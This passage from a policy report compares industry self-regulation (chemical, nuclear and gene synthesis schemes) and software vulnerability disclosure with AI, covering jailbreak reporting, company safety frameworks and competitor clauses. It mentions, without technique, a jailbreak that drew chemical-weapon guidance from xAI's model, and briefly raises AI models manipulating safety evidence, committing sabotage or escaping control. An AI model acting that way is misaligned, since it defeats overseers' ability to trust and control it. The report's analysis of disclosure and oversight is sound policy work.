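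Responsible Care had six codes with more than 100 management practices. The codes specified how companies should organise their environmental work, but not how far they should cut pollution. Each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress, and its chief executive signed the result. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

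In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether this was enough by studying 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Between 130 and 160 of those companies were members, and they owned about a third of the plants. Federal law required plants to report their releases of toxic chemicals, so King and Lenox did not have to rely on what companies told the association.

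They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and calculated what a plant of a given size and branch of the industry would normally emit. A plant that emitted more counted as dirty, even if its total was small. They then compared how much members and non-members improved from year to year.

Members of Responsible Care were dirtier than comparable companies to begin with, and they did not improve faster. They improved more slowly in the simpler regressions, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox allowed for fixed differences between companies. The study is therefore better evidence that the programme failed to help than that it did harm. The industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the whole period. Progress sped up after 1990, but only among non-members, perhaps because Responsible Care drew attention to them.

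Members may have reported their emissions more carefully than non-members, which would make them look dirtier in the study, and emissions are only one part of safety. The early programme may have done better at reducing accidents. Estimates for 1988 to 2001 range from 0.66 to 2.99 fewer accidents per 100 plants a year, depending on the statistical method.

In response to criticism, the association required every member to hire independent auditors from 2005. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado explained in a 2013 draft that the auditors certified that a company had a management system and was making progress, but did not hold it to any particular level of emissions. Their finished study, *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019), compared member and non-member plants before and after the change, using data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010, and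 found that certification had no discernible effect on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) made a similar comparison with 1,136 plants and found no significant effect on accidents.

Members nevertheless benefited from the programme. *Does Voluntary Self-Regulation Provide Regulatory Relief?* (Li and Khanna, 2018) found that they had fewer planned government inspections than other companies, and possibly more lenient ones. The whole industry benefited too. *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* (Barnett and King, 2008) measured how an accident at one chemical company affected the share prices of others in the same line of business. Before Bhopal, an average accident lowered those prices by about 0.3%. Between Bhopal and the start of Responsible Care it lowered them by about 1.1%, and afterwards the drop was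 negligible.

The programme seems to have relieved the companies of shared blame without making its members any quicker to clean up their plants. A joint pledge among AI companies could have the same effect. If it reassured the public and regulators before it changed anyone's conduct, the companies would have less reason to change.

### Gene synthesis

Companies that make DNA to order could unknowingly sell a customer the genes of a dangerous virus. In 2009 leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and adopted a common screening protocol, which they updated in 2017. Members check the ordered sequence and the customer, keep records, and follow guidelines for reporting worrying orders to the authorities, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*.

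The consortium estimates that its members have about 80% of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity, but a customer turned away by one supplier can try another. Screening costs money and delays orders, so a supplier that skips it can charge less and deliver faster. Benchtop machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory create another gap in screening. As with the unilateralist's curse, everyone's safety may depend on the least careful supplier.

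The US government has tried to influence the outsiders through their customers. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces US screening policy from voluntary guidance in 2010 to a condition on research funding. Under a framework that the White House released in April 2024, anyone who received federal money for life sciences research was to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screened. Suppliers could simply attest that they complied. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues in *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) that this left dangerous gaps, and it wants independent assessors to test how well the screening works.

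The policy stalled after a May 2025 executive order directed federal agencies to revise or replace the framework. In June 2026 scientists, technologists, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening in an open letter, GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). In September 2026, on ASPR's page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, the government was still promising an update once the new version was ready. After 17 years of voluntary screening, American suppliers still had no general legal duty to screen.

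### Which conditions mattered

| Case | Who had to cooperate | Chance of noticing a breach | Shared blame for one accident | Sanctions | State backing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | A small research community | Fairly high, on publication | Likely | Loss of reputation; later, loss of funding | NIH guidelines from 1976 |
| H5N1 | 40 signatories and their laboratories | Fairly high, on publication | Likely | Loss of reputation | Funding agencies |
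| Nuclear power | 26 utilities in 2011 | High, through inspections | Very strong | Peer pressure, insurance costs, dismissal of managers | A regulator that can close plants |
| Chemicals | About 180 US companies | Low for the codes, high for emissions | Strong after Bhopal | Expulsion, never used | Pollution law, but no enforcement of the codes |
| Gene synthesis | Every supplier in the world | Low without test orders | Likely | Few | Guidance, and a funding rule under revision |

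Only INPO met all five conditions. Companies in Responsible Care were often blamed for one another's failures, but little stopped a company from signing the codes and carrying on as before. The biologists restrained themselves with almost no sanctions, though for much shorter periods.

Five cases cannot show which condition matters most, and the evidence on them is uneven. Responsible Care is the only scheme here whose members researchers have compared with similar companies outside it, and its results were disappointing. INPO has a much better reputation but no comparison group. King and Lenox caution against drawing general conclusions from one programme, though they suspect INPO did better because a regulator backed it.

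### How far AI resembles them

Agreement should be easier for frontier AI developers than it was for nuclear utilities in one respect, because there are fewer of them. But every American nuclear operator joined INPO, while the standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would have no authority over xAI or foreign developers unless they chose to join. If they stayed out, a user whom the founders refused could go to a less careful company, which is the same problem the gene synthesis consortium has.

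In AI, outsiders can spot a missing system card far more easily than a badly run test. Chemical plants were easier to check because the law required them to report the weight of each toxic chemical they released. Without those reports, King and Lenox could not have found that Responsible Care members were doing no better than other companies. AI has no comparable measure of danger, and its safety frameworks share a weakness with the Responsible Care codes in that each company largely decides for itself what counts as enough.

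It is harder to say whether AI companies would share the blame for one company's accident. Nuclear utilities were sure they would. One chief executive told the others, "Each licensee is a hostage of every other licensee." Electricity has other sources, so the public could have given up nuclear power. Taylor and Wolak see much less of this discipline in banking, because people regard the financial sector as essential whatever one bank does.

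AI might follow either pattern. An ordinary scandal, such as a chatbot that insults its users, may send customers to competitors, which would give those competitors a commercial reason to publicise it. A disaster that killed many people would be more likely to bring restrictions on every company. If so, AI companies share an interest in preventing each other's catastrophes, but not necessarily each other's smaller failures. As AI products become harder to do without, even a catastrophe might harm the other companies less.

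The gap is widest on sanctions and state backing. No law makes OpenAI contribute when a Google model causes damage, and frontier developers do not need a competitor's good opinion to get insurance. FINRA answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), but the planned standards body modelled on it would have no such overseer. The oil spill commission illustrates what can happen without firm oversight with a voluntary programme the SEC began in 2004, which left large investment banks to assess their own risks. The SEC's chairman ended the programme in 2008, during the financial crisis, and called it "fundamentally flawed".

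Even with a strong regulator, INPO might be a poor model for AI because nuclear utilities barely competed. Government agencies regulated their revenues, so a utility gained little by taking risks. Taylor and Wolak worry that this is changing as more plants sell electricity on open markets. A nuclear plant can produce a megawatt-hour for about $15, and in the summer of 2011 the price in Texas reached $3,000. Prices like that give an owner a strong incentive to keep running a plant that should shut down for safety reasons. AI companies face similar pressure whenever a rival is about to launch a better model.

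Utilities could lend each other inspectors because they had few secrets to protect, but an OpenAI engineer who spent two weeks inside Google DeepMind would learn a great deal of commercial value. AI companies would probably have to rely on embedded evaluators instead. INPO's inspectors also knew what a well-run plant looked like, while AI researchers still disagree about how to tell whether a model is safe. And an inspector who came every 24 months would miss most of a company's models. One advantage for AI is that a developer can withdraw a hosted model within minutes, whereas no one can recall a virus or repair a melted core.

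Inspectors at the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) wrote more frankly once fewer people could read their reports, which is some support for warning companies privately rather than flagging risks publicly. But the utilities knew that INPO could go to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission if they ignored it. An AI company that raises a concern privately with a rival usually has no such threat, which makes a public flag more tempting.

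King and Lenox instead think that industry schemes need "informed outsiders", such as a regulator, an independent certifier, the press or a campaign group, partly so that companies can't use sanctions as a weapon against each other. On that view, a company with evidence against a rival should first take it to an outsider who can check it. This works only if the outsider has enough access and enough power to act, and the auditors who certified chemical companies from 2005 apparently had too little access or too little power.

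## The software security precedent: publishing flaws in another company's product

Software companies criticise each other publicly, unlike nuclear utilities, which do so in private. Google has been the most systematic. In 2014 it set up Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws in widely used software, including Microsoft's and Apple's, and publishes the details even if the vendor has not fixed the flaws. A security flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake that lets an attacker do something the software should prevent, such as reading another person's files.

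### From private report to publication

If a researcher publishes a flaw at once, attackers can use it before anyone has a patch. But if the researcher tells only the vendor, the vendor may put off the patch, and attackers may find the flaw themselves. Coordinated vulnerability disclosure is the usual compromise. The researcher privately sends the vendor enough detail to reproduce the flaw, and the two agree on a publication date or the researcher sets one. The vendor writes and distributes a patch, and then the researcher publishes the technical details so that other people can check the patch and avoid the same mistake.

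When a flaw affects several vendors, a coordinator can take over the disclosure. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done this since 1988, as Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) recount in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. CERT/CC passes the report to every affected vendor, arranges a period of secrecy, and publishes an advisory once fixes are out.

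Google's Project Zero gives vendors 90 days to patch a flaw and publishes the details at the deadline if they don't, according to its policy page (Google Project Zero, 2019). If the vendor releases a patch in time, the team publishes the details 30 days after the patch, so a flaw patched on day 40 is published on day 70. A vendor whose patch is nearly ready can ask for up to 14 more days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline is only seven days, because secrecy then mostly keeps victims from learning about it.

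The team has adjusted this rule several times. It used to choose whether to publish when a patch came out or after 90 days. In 2020 it began waiting the full 90 days by default, partly to encourage more thorough patches, according to ITPro's *Google’s Project Zero rolls out automatic 90-day disclosures*. In 2021 it added the 30 days for installing patches, as ITPro's *Google's Project Zero trials 120 day disclosure window for new software flaws* reports.

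In July 2025 Project Zero also began a trial of announcing each report within about a week of sending it to the vendor. The announcement gives the vendor, the product, the date of the report and the deadline, but nothing about the flaw (Willis, 2025). The trial was still running in November 2026, when Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* page listed new reports to Apple with a deadline of 28 January 2027.

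An AI company could copy this format by announcing that it had warned a rival about a model, without describing the problem. That would put some pressure on the rival and teach nobody how to misuse the model. But the rival's customers would have only the accusation to judge by, perhaps for months.

### Quarrels over the deadline

On 11 January 2015, Google's Project Zero published a Windows flaw two days before Microsoft was due to patch it, although Microsoft had asked Google to wait. Chris Betz, who ran Microsoft's security response team, complained that the decision felt more like a "gotcha" than a matter of principle, and that customers might suffer for it. Later that month, Project Zero published three unpatched flaws in Apple's OS X. In February, Google introduced the 14-day extension.

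The argument resumed in October 2016, when a different Google team published a Windows flaw ten days after reporting it to Microsoft. Attackers were already using the flaw. Microsoft said Google had increased the risk to customers, and released a patch eight days after the disclosure.

Microsoft's complaint about the two days seems fair taken alone, but a fixed deadline makes it harder to suspect Google of bias. If Google granted extensions whenever it liked, it could be lenient with partners and strict with rivals, and nobody could tell whether it had chosen a date to protect users or to embarrass a competitor. It also helps that Project Zero looks for flaws in Google's own products. Of the 376 flaws it reported under the standard deadline between 2019 and 2021, 96 were in Microsoft's products, 85 in Apple's and 60 in Google's (Schoen, 2022).

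Vendors fixed 351 of the 376, or 93%. They declined to fix 14, and 11 were still open when Schoen wrote. TechRadar's *Google has some surprisingly good news about the state of online security* gives the average number of days that the three largest recipients took:

| Vendor | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple | 71 | 63 | 64 |
| Microsoft | 85 | 87 | 76 |
| Google | 49 | 22 | 53 |

Google was the fastest vendor every year in a comparison based on its own data. The averages are all under 90 days, as one would expect if the deadline worked, but they can't show how long the same vendors would have taken without it.

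### Does publicity speed up repairs?

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, come closer to answering this. They combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, a website that catalogued flaws, and compared how quickly vendors patched public flaws and those still secret. Disclosure made a vendor that had not yet released a patch 137% more likely to do so at any given moment. Immediate disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days.

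Vendors also responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled. Arora and colleagues suggest that vendors had better lines of communication with CERT/CC and valued its analysis. An AI company with evidence against a rival might likewise get a faster response by sending it through a coordinator that the rival trusts.

The main difficulty in measuring the effect of disclosure is that flaws did not become public at random. Shape of Code's *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (2016) re-analysed the researchers' shared data from 2001 to 2003. In the raw figures, public flaws stayed unpatched for longer than private ones, probably because people tended to report the most dangerous flaws privately and vendors fixed those first. The blog concludes that publicity does help once severity is taken into account, but the coefficients it prints seem to indicate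 the opposite, and its model fits the data poorly. The result evidently depends a good deal on how one adjusts for severity. The data also predate Project Zero, and they measure the effect of publication itself, whereas a 90-day deadline works mainly through the threat of publication.

AI provides a small piece of evidence too. In 2018 the Gender Shades audit reported that face-analysis products from IBM, Microsoft and Face++ misjudged the sex of darker-skinned women far more often than that of lighter-skinned men. The auditors had sent the companies their results before publishing them. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) tested the products again and found that all three companies had released new versions within seven months, which cut the error rate for darker-skinned women by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named, had error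 rates of 31% and 23% for the same group. Five companies are too few to prove much, and the auditors were academics rather than competitors. But the named companies could fix the fault, and anyone could measure whether they had.

Publication also helps attackers. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraş, 2012) studied records from 11 million computers and found that attacks on a flaw increased by as much as 100,000 times after its disclosure. Attackers were already using all 18 flaws in the study before publication, so the figure may not hold for flaws in general. Publication mostly turned a few careful attacks into many indiscriminate ones, but secrecy had not kept the victims safe either, since the attackers had typically been at work for about ten months by then.

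*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) treats the length of the secret period as a policy tool that affects both how soon a vendor patches and how good the patch is. A vendor bears only part of the harm when criminals attack its customers, so it may take longer to patch than would be best for everyone. A deadline can correct this if the vendor is able to write a patch and the researcher is willing to publish.

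### Where AI models differ

Neither condition is certain to hold for an AI model. The closest thing to a software vulnerability is a jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer requests it should refuse. The developer of a hosted model can often block a particular jailbreak for every user at once, so users don't need 30 days to install a patch. But the dangerous knowledge remains in the model, and somebody may find another way to reach it. Google warns in its disclosure policy that fully preventing jailbreaks "may be completely infeasible" (Piao, Li and Woods, 2025, *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*). Barton-Cooper and Gleave are more optimistic, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples.

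When a model's weights can be downloaded, a disclosure deadline only gives the developer time to withdraw the file and warn users, because copies already downloaded stay unrepaired. After the deadline, a critic could describe what the model will do without explaining how to make it do so. Outsiders couldn't check that claim, but an independent tester could examine the details in confidence and confirm the result.

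The threat to publish is also less believable when the flaw could help someone kill large numbers of people. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a jailbreak that worked across a wide range of harmful requests, and included redacted evidence that the model would give step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper received only an automated reply. A Project Zero researcher in that position would have published after 90 days, but a responsible person could hardly publish the jailbreak while it still worked, and xAI presumably knew that.

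Jailbreaks also differ from software flaws in that one jailbreak may work on many companies' models. A company that published a jailbreak for a rival's model might endanger its own users, and it might also mislead people if it named only the rival. Members of the Frontier Model Forum exchange jailbreaks in confidence, but that may not protect users of non-members' models.

Software companies also share a scale for rating the severity of flaws, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which runs from 0 to 10. Experts argue about individual scores, but a vendor can't easily call the same flaw trivial in its own product and critical in a competitor's. AI developers mostly grade jailbreaks themselves, often by criteria they do not publish. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that because jailbreaks will never be fully solved, companies have to decide which ones to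 deal with first, which makes a shared scale even more important.

AI flaws can be hard to reproduce because a model may answer the same request differently each time. The organisers of a 2024 trial at the hacker conference DEF CON therefore asked for statistically valid reports and had an independent panel settle disputes.

The software procedure works better for missing paperwork. A company could privately ask a rival for a missing system card and warn that it would raise the matter publicly after, say, two weeks. The rival can produce the document if it has done the tests, and the complaint gives attackers little help. Ninety days would probably be too long, because the rival might have replaced the model by then.

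### Reporting schemes for AI flaws

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, makes three proposals. Researchers should report flaws in a standard format and follow agreed rules of conduct. Developers should accept reports on a broad range of flaws and promise not to punish people who investigate in good faith. And someone should build a system that sends each report to every company the flaw may affect.

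Piao and colleagues examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no reporting channel. Of the 11 policies that mentioned jailbreaks, only three accepted reports of them as eligible. Of the ten that mentioned model extraction, in which an outsider secretly copies a company's model, nine accepted reports of it. This difference is not surprising, because extraction deprives the developer of its intellectual property, while the harm from a jailbreak may fall on other people.

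In *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) turned the proposal for shared reports into a working tool. They defined a flaw broadly, as conditions or behaviour that allow someone to violate a policy on an AI system's safety, security or other undesirable effects, whether or not harm has already occurred. They compared 12 existing reporting systems, consulted 49 experts, and found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors.

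A person using FLARE-AI first says whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could exploit it deliberately, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. The tool directs reports involving such material elsewhere, because even possessing the evidence may be illegal. Only six fields are required. The tool then produces a standard report, which the person can keep or send to several recipients at once, including developers, government agencies, public databases and CERT/CC. Staff from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google advised on the design. Anyone, including a rival company, could use the tool to report a flaw in any company's system. Longpre and colleagues have not yet measured whether it gets flaws fixed sooner.

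By August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only frontier developers with definite routes for reporting jailbreaks, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Both companies paid for jailbreaks that elicit help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but participants had to sign non-disclosure agreements. Anthropic's agreement covered even flaws it had already fixed. It was unclear whether participants could tell another developer about a jailbreak that also worked on that developer's model. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (by then renamed SpaceXAI) excluded jailbreaks from their vulnerability programmes.

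Anthropic's newer programme for cyberattack jailbreaks is much closer to ordinary software practice. The company set it up after the US government shut down access to its Claude Fable 5 model within days of launch over an alleged cyberattack jailbreak. Anyone can submit a report without a non-disclosure agreement, publish the finding once they agree the timing with Anthropic, and tell other affected companies. The programme pays nothing and covers one model. Anthropic also worked with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework, an early version of a common severity scale, though only for cyberattacks.

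Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearinghouse to do for all jailbreaks what CERT/CC does for software flaws. It would grade each report against a public standard, notify every affected developer and the relevant governments at the same time, and publish how long each developer took to respond. Gleave has a professional interest in this, because FAR.AI, the nonprofit Gleave runs, tests models for frontier developers. Under the plan, developers would pay for the rewards, which would give the clearinghouse a reason not to offend them. Project Zero has a similar problem because Google pays its staff. It deals with this partly by holding Google to the same deadline as other companies.

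## Company policies and expert surveys: which releases are unacceptable, and what a rival's release changes

When an AI company criticizes a rival's release, the best available standard is often the rival's own safety framework, which the rival can hardly call unfair. The leading companies' frameworks agree on enough to yield a short list of practices that every frontier developer should avoid and can watch for in others. But by October 2025, at least six companies had written frameworks under which their safeguards could depend on rivals' models, so one careless release might lower the standard for the rest.

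### Five practices to avoid

The most detailed source for such a list is Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). Version 3.4 took effect in July 2026 and was still the newest when Anthropic updated its policy page on 2 December. A table in the policy sets out what Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should do once its models gain certain dangerous abilities. One row covers models that could help people with basic scientific training make known chemical or biological weapons, and another covers models that could stand in for the few leading specialists able to design new ones. A third covers AI systems with enough access to commit sabotage with catastrophic consequences, and the last covers AI that automates research, including AI research.

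In each case Anthropic wants the developer to make a "strong argument" that its models will not make a catastrophe much more likely. Anthropic doesn't specify the tests behind that argument, because it thinks the technology is changing too fast. This table, the rest of the policy, and the frameworks of OpenAI and Google DeepMind imply that five practices are bad.

| Practice to avoid | Basis in Anthropic's policy | Basis at OpenAI or Google DeepMind |
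|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model without testing for dangerous capabilities | Anthropic reports on its tests every three to six months, and separately on any much more capable model | OpenAI uses tests to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold |
| Launching without a system card | Anthropic publishes a card with each new model | OpenAI planned to publish reports on capabilities and safeguards with each launch |
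| Using weaker safeguards than the company's own framework requires | Anthropic promises to keep its protections against weapons misuse at least as strong as they are | OpenAI promises to say so publicly if it lowers its requirements because of a rival |
| Publishing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities | Stolen weights should not make a catastrophe much more likely | Google DeepMind recommends security levels for such models, but may relax them for a beneficial open release |
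| Using a dangerous model internally without enough control | Developers should show that their own AI systems will not commit catastrophic sabotage | OpenAI's framework has a section on adding safeguards before internal use |

OpenAI's entries come mainly from its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) still called the foundation of its approach in May 2026. The Decoder reported the plan to publish with each launch. Google DeepMind's entries come from the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, as GovAI quotes it.

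Of the five, testing is the least controversial, because a company that has not tested a model can't know which safeguards its own framework calls for. Anthropic's table doesn't mention system cards, so the case for them rests more on company practice and, since SB 53, on California law.

The table doesn't mention open release either. But under it, developers should show that thieves could not use a model's weights to cause a catastrophe, and publishing the weights gives everyone the access a thief would have. Google DeepMind's standard is more flexible, since the company may accept weaker security if it judges that the benefits of open release outweigh the risks. A critic who relied on that standard would have to argue about that balance in each case.

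Anthropic recommends that, once AI can automate research, a developer should be able to stop even its chief executive from misusing a model internally. It also recommends treating evidence of the model's safety with suspicion, because the model may have manipulated it. Rivals can rarely see these internal practices, so they would struggle to catch a developer that ignored the recommendations. However, Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of concluding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed.

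xAI has been accused of breaking its own framework. Such a charge is hard to dismiss if the framework is clear, but many frameworks aren't. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls OpenAI's standard for highly capable models "super vague". Under that standard, safeguards should "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but an outsider can't tell how much is enough. A company can also avoid breaking promises by making few of them, so a critic should check both whether a rival kept to its framework and how that framework compares with other companies'.

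### What experts recommend and fear

Experts broadly support the same practices. In *Towards Best Practices in AGI Safety and Governance* (2023), Schuett and colleagues sent 50 proposals to 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. Of those, 98% agreed that companies should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities, let third parties audit their models, have people attack the models to find weaknesses, and restrict how customers use them.

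On average, the respondents agreed with all 50 proposals. These included releasing powerful models in stages, notifying other companies before a release, and letting researchers from other companies examine a model beforehand. The last two would let a competitor object before launch, while a warning about open weights can still help. But the survey is small and more than three years old, and respondents could endorse a proposal without having to follow it.

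For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues surveyed a larger group of 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 AI risks. They used three rounds of the Delphi method, in which participants give anonymous ratings with reasons, read one another's answers, and can then revise their own. One risk was "competitive dynamics", meaning that companies or states race to build and deploy AI and so become more likely to release unsafe systems.

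Competitive dynamics tied with dangerous capabilities and with weapons and cyberattacks for the highest average severity, at 3.49 out of 5. The experts estimated a 16.6% chance (95% confidence interval 12.0% to 21.6%) that competitive dynamics would cause a catastrophe by late 2030 if companies and governments took no new measures. More than a million deaths would count as a catastrophe, but so would $100 billion of damage, a much lower threshold.

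With "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures, the estimate for racing fell to 7%, while the estimate for weapons and cyberattacks fell less steeply, from 21% to 12%. Experts may therefore think racing is easier to curb, but Saeri and colleagues described the measures so briefly that the experts may have imagined different ones. For most risks, the experts assigned the most responsibility to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance bodies such as governments and regulators.

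Neither survey included a question about whether companies should criticise each other in public. But the Delphi study found that many experts regard competition as a danger comparable to the capabilities themselves. That makes it more worrying when a company promises to be careful only as long as its competitors are.

### How companies tie their safeguards to their rivals'

A competitor clause is a passage in a safety framework that makes a company's safeguards depend on what rivals do. In October 2025, GovAI examined the frameworks of thirteen organisations and found that at least six referred to rivals' models, openly or by implication. These six were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

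The clauses rest on marginal risk, which depends on the baseline. A company might compare its model with what people can do without AI, with the models available in 2023, or with its own previous model. Such comparisons are often sensible, partly because total risk is hard to estimate. Comparing the model with a competitor's is more unusual. GovAI finds it hard to imagine an aviation company persuading its regulator to accept weaker safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

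Anthropic's clause at the time applied if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic "might decide to lower" its own safeguards in that case, because its contribution to the danger would be small. If it did, it would acknowledge the overall level of risk and press the US government to regulate. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, was much narrower. It mentioned only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and the company would have acted only in consultation with governments.

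OpenAI's clause drew immediate criticism when it was introduced in April 2025 (Fortune, 2025). It applies if OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that a rival has developed or released a model with dangerous capabilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI may then lower its own requirements on four conditions. The change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI must acknowledge it publicly, its safeguards must remain more protective than the rival's, and it must share information that supports this claim.

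Under its February 2025 framework, Google DeepMind's adoption of some protocols depended on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. The company removed that condition in September 2025 but kept a milder version. It still considers its security recommendations "of limited social utility" unless the whole field applies them, and it may relax them for a model that is no more capable than public models with weaker security. The passages GovAI quotes contain no promise to announce that it has done so.

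The public acknowledgement OpenAI promises would come close to flagging a rival. OpenAI would be saying that another developer had built a dangerous model with inadequate safeguards, though the clause doesn't require it to name the developer. It would also be making the accusation to justify spending less on its own safeguards, so readers would have good reason to ask for the evidence.

Meta, Microsoft and Amazon assess a model's risk partly by comparing it with what is already available. Meta counts a model as critically risky only if a catastrophe would not happen without "this particular model". Microsoft considers what a model adds to existing tools, including open-weight models, and Amazon considers what a model adds to public research and existing tools. Under rules like these, a careless release by someone else could keep a company's next model below the threshold without the company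 having to lower a safeguard or announce that it had. Outsiders can more easily monitor a public promise like OpenAI's.

### Could a company apply such a clause correctly?

Competitor clauses rest on a reasonable idea. If anyone can already get dangerous help from one model, other companies may achieve little by refusing to give it, and their safeguards take time and money. But GovAI argues that a company must get three judgements right before it can safely act on this reasoning, and that the frameworks don't explain how to make any of them.

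The company must first establish that the rival's model has crossed a dangerous threshold. This is difficult even for a company's own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards because it could not determine whether the model needed them. To assess a rival's model, a company would have to rely partly on the rival's published results, which may be incomplete or exaggerated.

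The company must then show that the rival lacks equivalent safeguards. Companies keep some safeguards secret, and a model's behaviour does not reveal them all. Two companies can also achieve the same level of protection by different methods. Since companies cannot rigorously measure how well their own safeguards work, they are unlikely to judge a competitor's accurately.

Finally, the company must show that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully raise the total risk. For deliberate misuse, this holds only if three things are true:

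- **Awareness.** People who want to do harm know that the rival's model will help them. GovAI considers this questionable, because they may simply use the best-known model.
- **Low switching costs.** They can easily move to the rival's model. This is also questionable, particularly if they would have to set up an open-weight model themselves.
- **No complementarity.** Having two unguarded models is no more useful to them than having one. GovAI considers this unlikely, since models have different strengths that people can combine.

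Suppose 100 people want help with an attack, and half use a careless company's model while the other half use a careful company's. When the careful company refuses, 30 of its 50 users switch to the careless one and 20 give up, so 80 people get help. If the careful company then drops its safeguards, reasoning that the help is available anyway, all 100 get help.

The reasoning is weaker still for accidents. If chatbots sometimes give dangerous medical advice or worsen a mental illness, the harm grows with the number of people exposed, whichever company's chatbot they use. The reasoning is weakest for loss of control. If two models each have an independent 1% chance of escaping human control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%, and GovAI adds that escaped models might make each other more dangerous.

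A company under commercial pressure has reason to overrate its own safeguards and underrate its competitor's, and this bias makes mistakes more likely. A company deciding whether to publicly flag a rival's release faces much the same temptation and needs some of the same evidence. A company should therefore be at least as sure of a rival's failings before it relaxes its own safeguards as before it criticises the rival in public.

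### Racing to the bottom, or slowly coming to the boil

Even if companies judged all this perfectly, GovAI argues, competitor clauses could still erode standards, either suddenly or gradually.

In a "race to the bottom", companies copy the first one to abandon a safeguard, so the least responsible company sets the standard for the industry. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than such a rival offers some defence. If every company kept that promise, none would adopt weaker safeguards than the most careless of them already had, but one newcomer with no such rule could still lead the rest to weaken theirs almost to its level.

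In the "boiling frog" scenario, no company defects, but each slightly riskier release becomes part of the next company's baseline. Six successive increases of 5% would raise total risk by 34%. A critic would have trouble flagging this because no company would be the obvious offender. Comparing releases with a fixed baseline, such as the models of 2023, would at least make the total increase visible.

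The clauses could also hurt the companies that use them. The public may lose trust in a company that weakens its safeguards, and a court may be less forgiving if the company had already recognised the danger. GovAI compares this to the case of a worker who falls ill after being exposed to asbestos at several mines. Each mine's owner could argue that the other mines would have caused the illness anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all the owners liable.

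### Anthropic's change of course

Until February 2026, Anthropic presented its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a "public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risk acceptable. The competitor clause was in a footnote. Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* points out that this clause made all the commitments conditional in principle, but that many readers thought they were binding and Anthropic didn't correct them.

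Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy (24 February 2026) separated what Anthropic would do whatever other companies did from what it thought the whole industry should do. Anthropic's own commitments include keeping its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons. The industry-wide recommendations include security strong enough to stop hostile states from stealing a model's weights, which the old policy had treated as something Anthropic itself would have to provide in the future.

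Anthropic's old policy started with strict requirements that the company could relax if competitors were careless, while the new one starts with looser requirements that it promises to tighten if competitors are careful or if Anthropic has a clear lead. Williams and Freund stress that Anthropic did not weaken any safeguard already in place.

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but those tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also left the matter unclear. Second, governments had become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, one company might be unable to achieve the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND described its highest level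 of security as "currently not possible".

### What Appendix A commits Anthropic to

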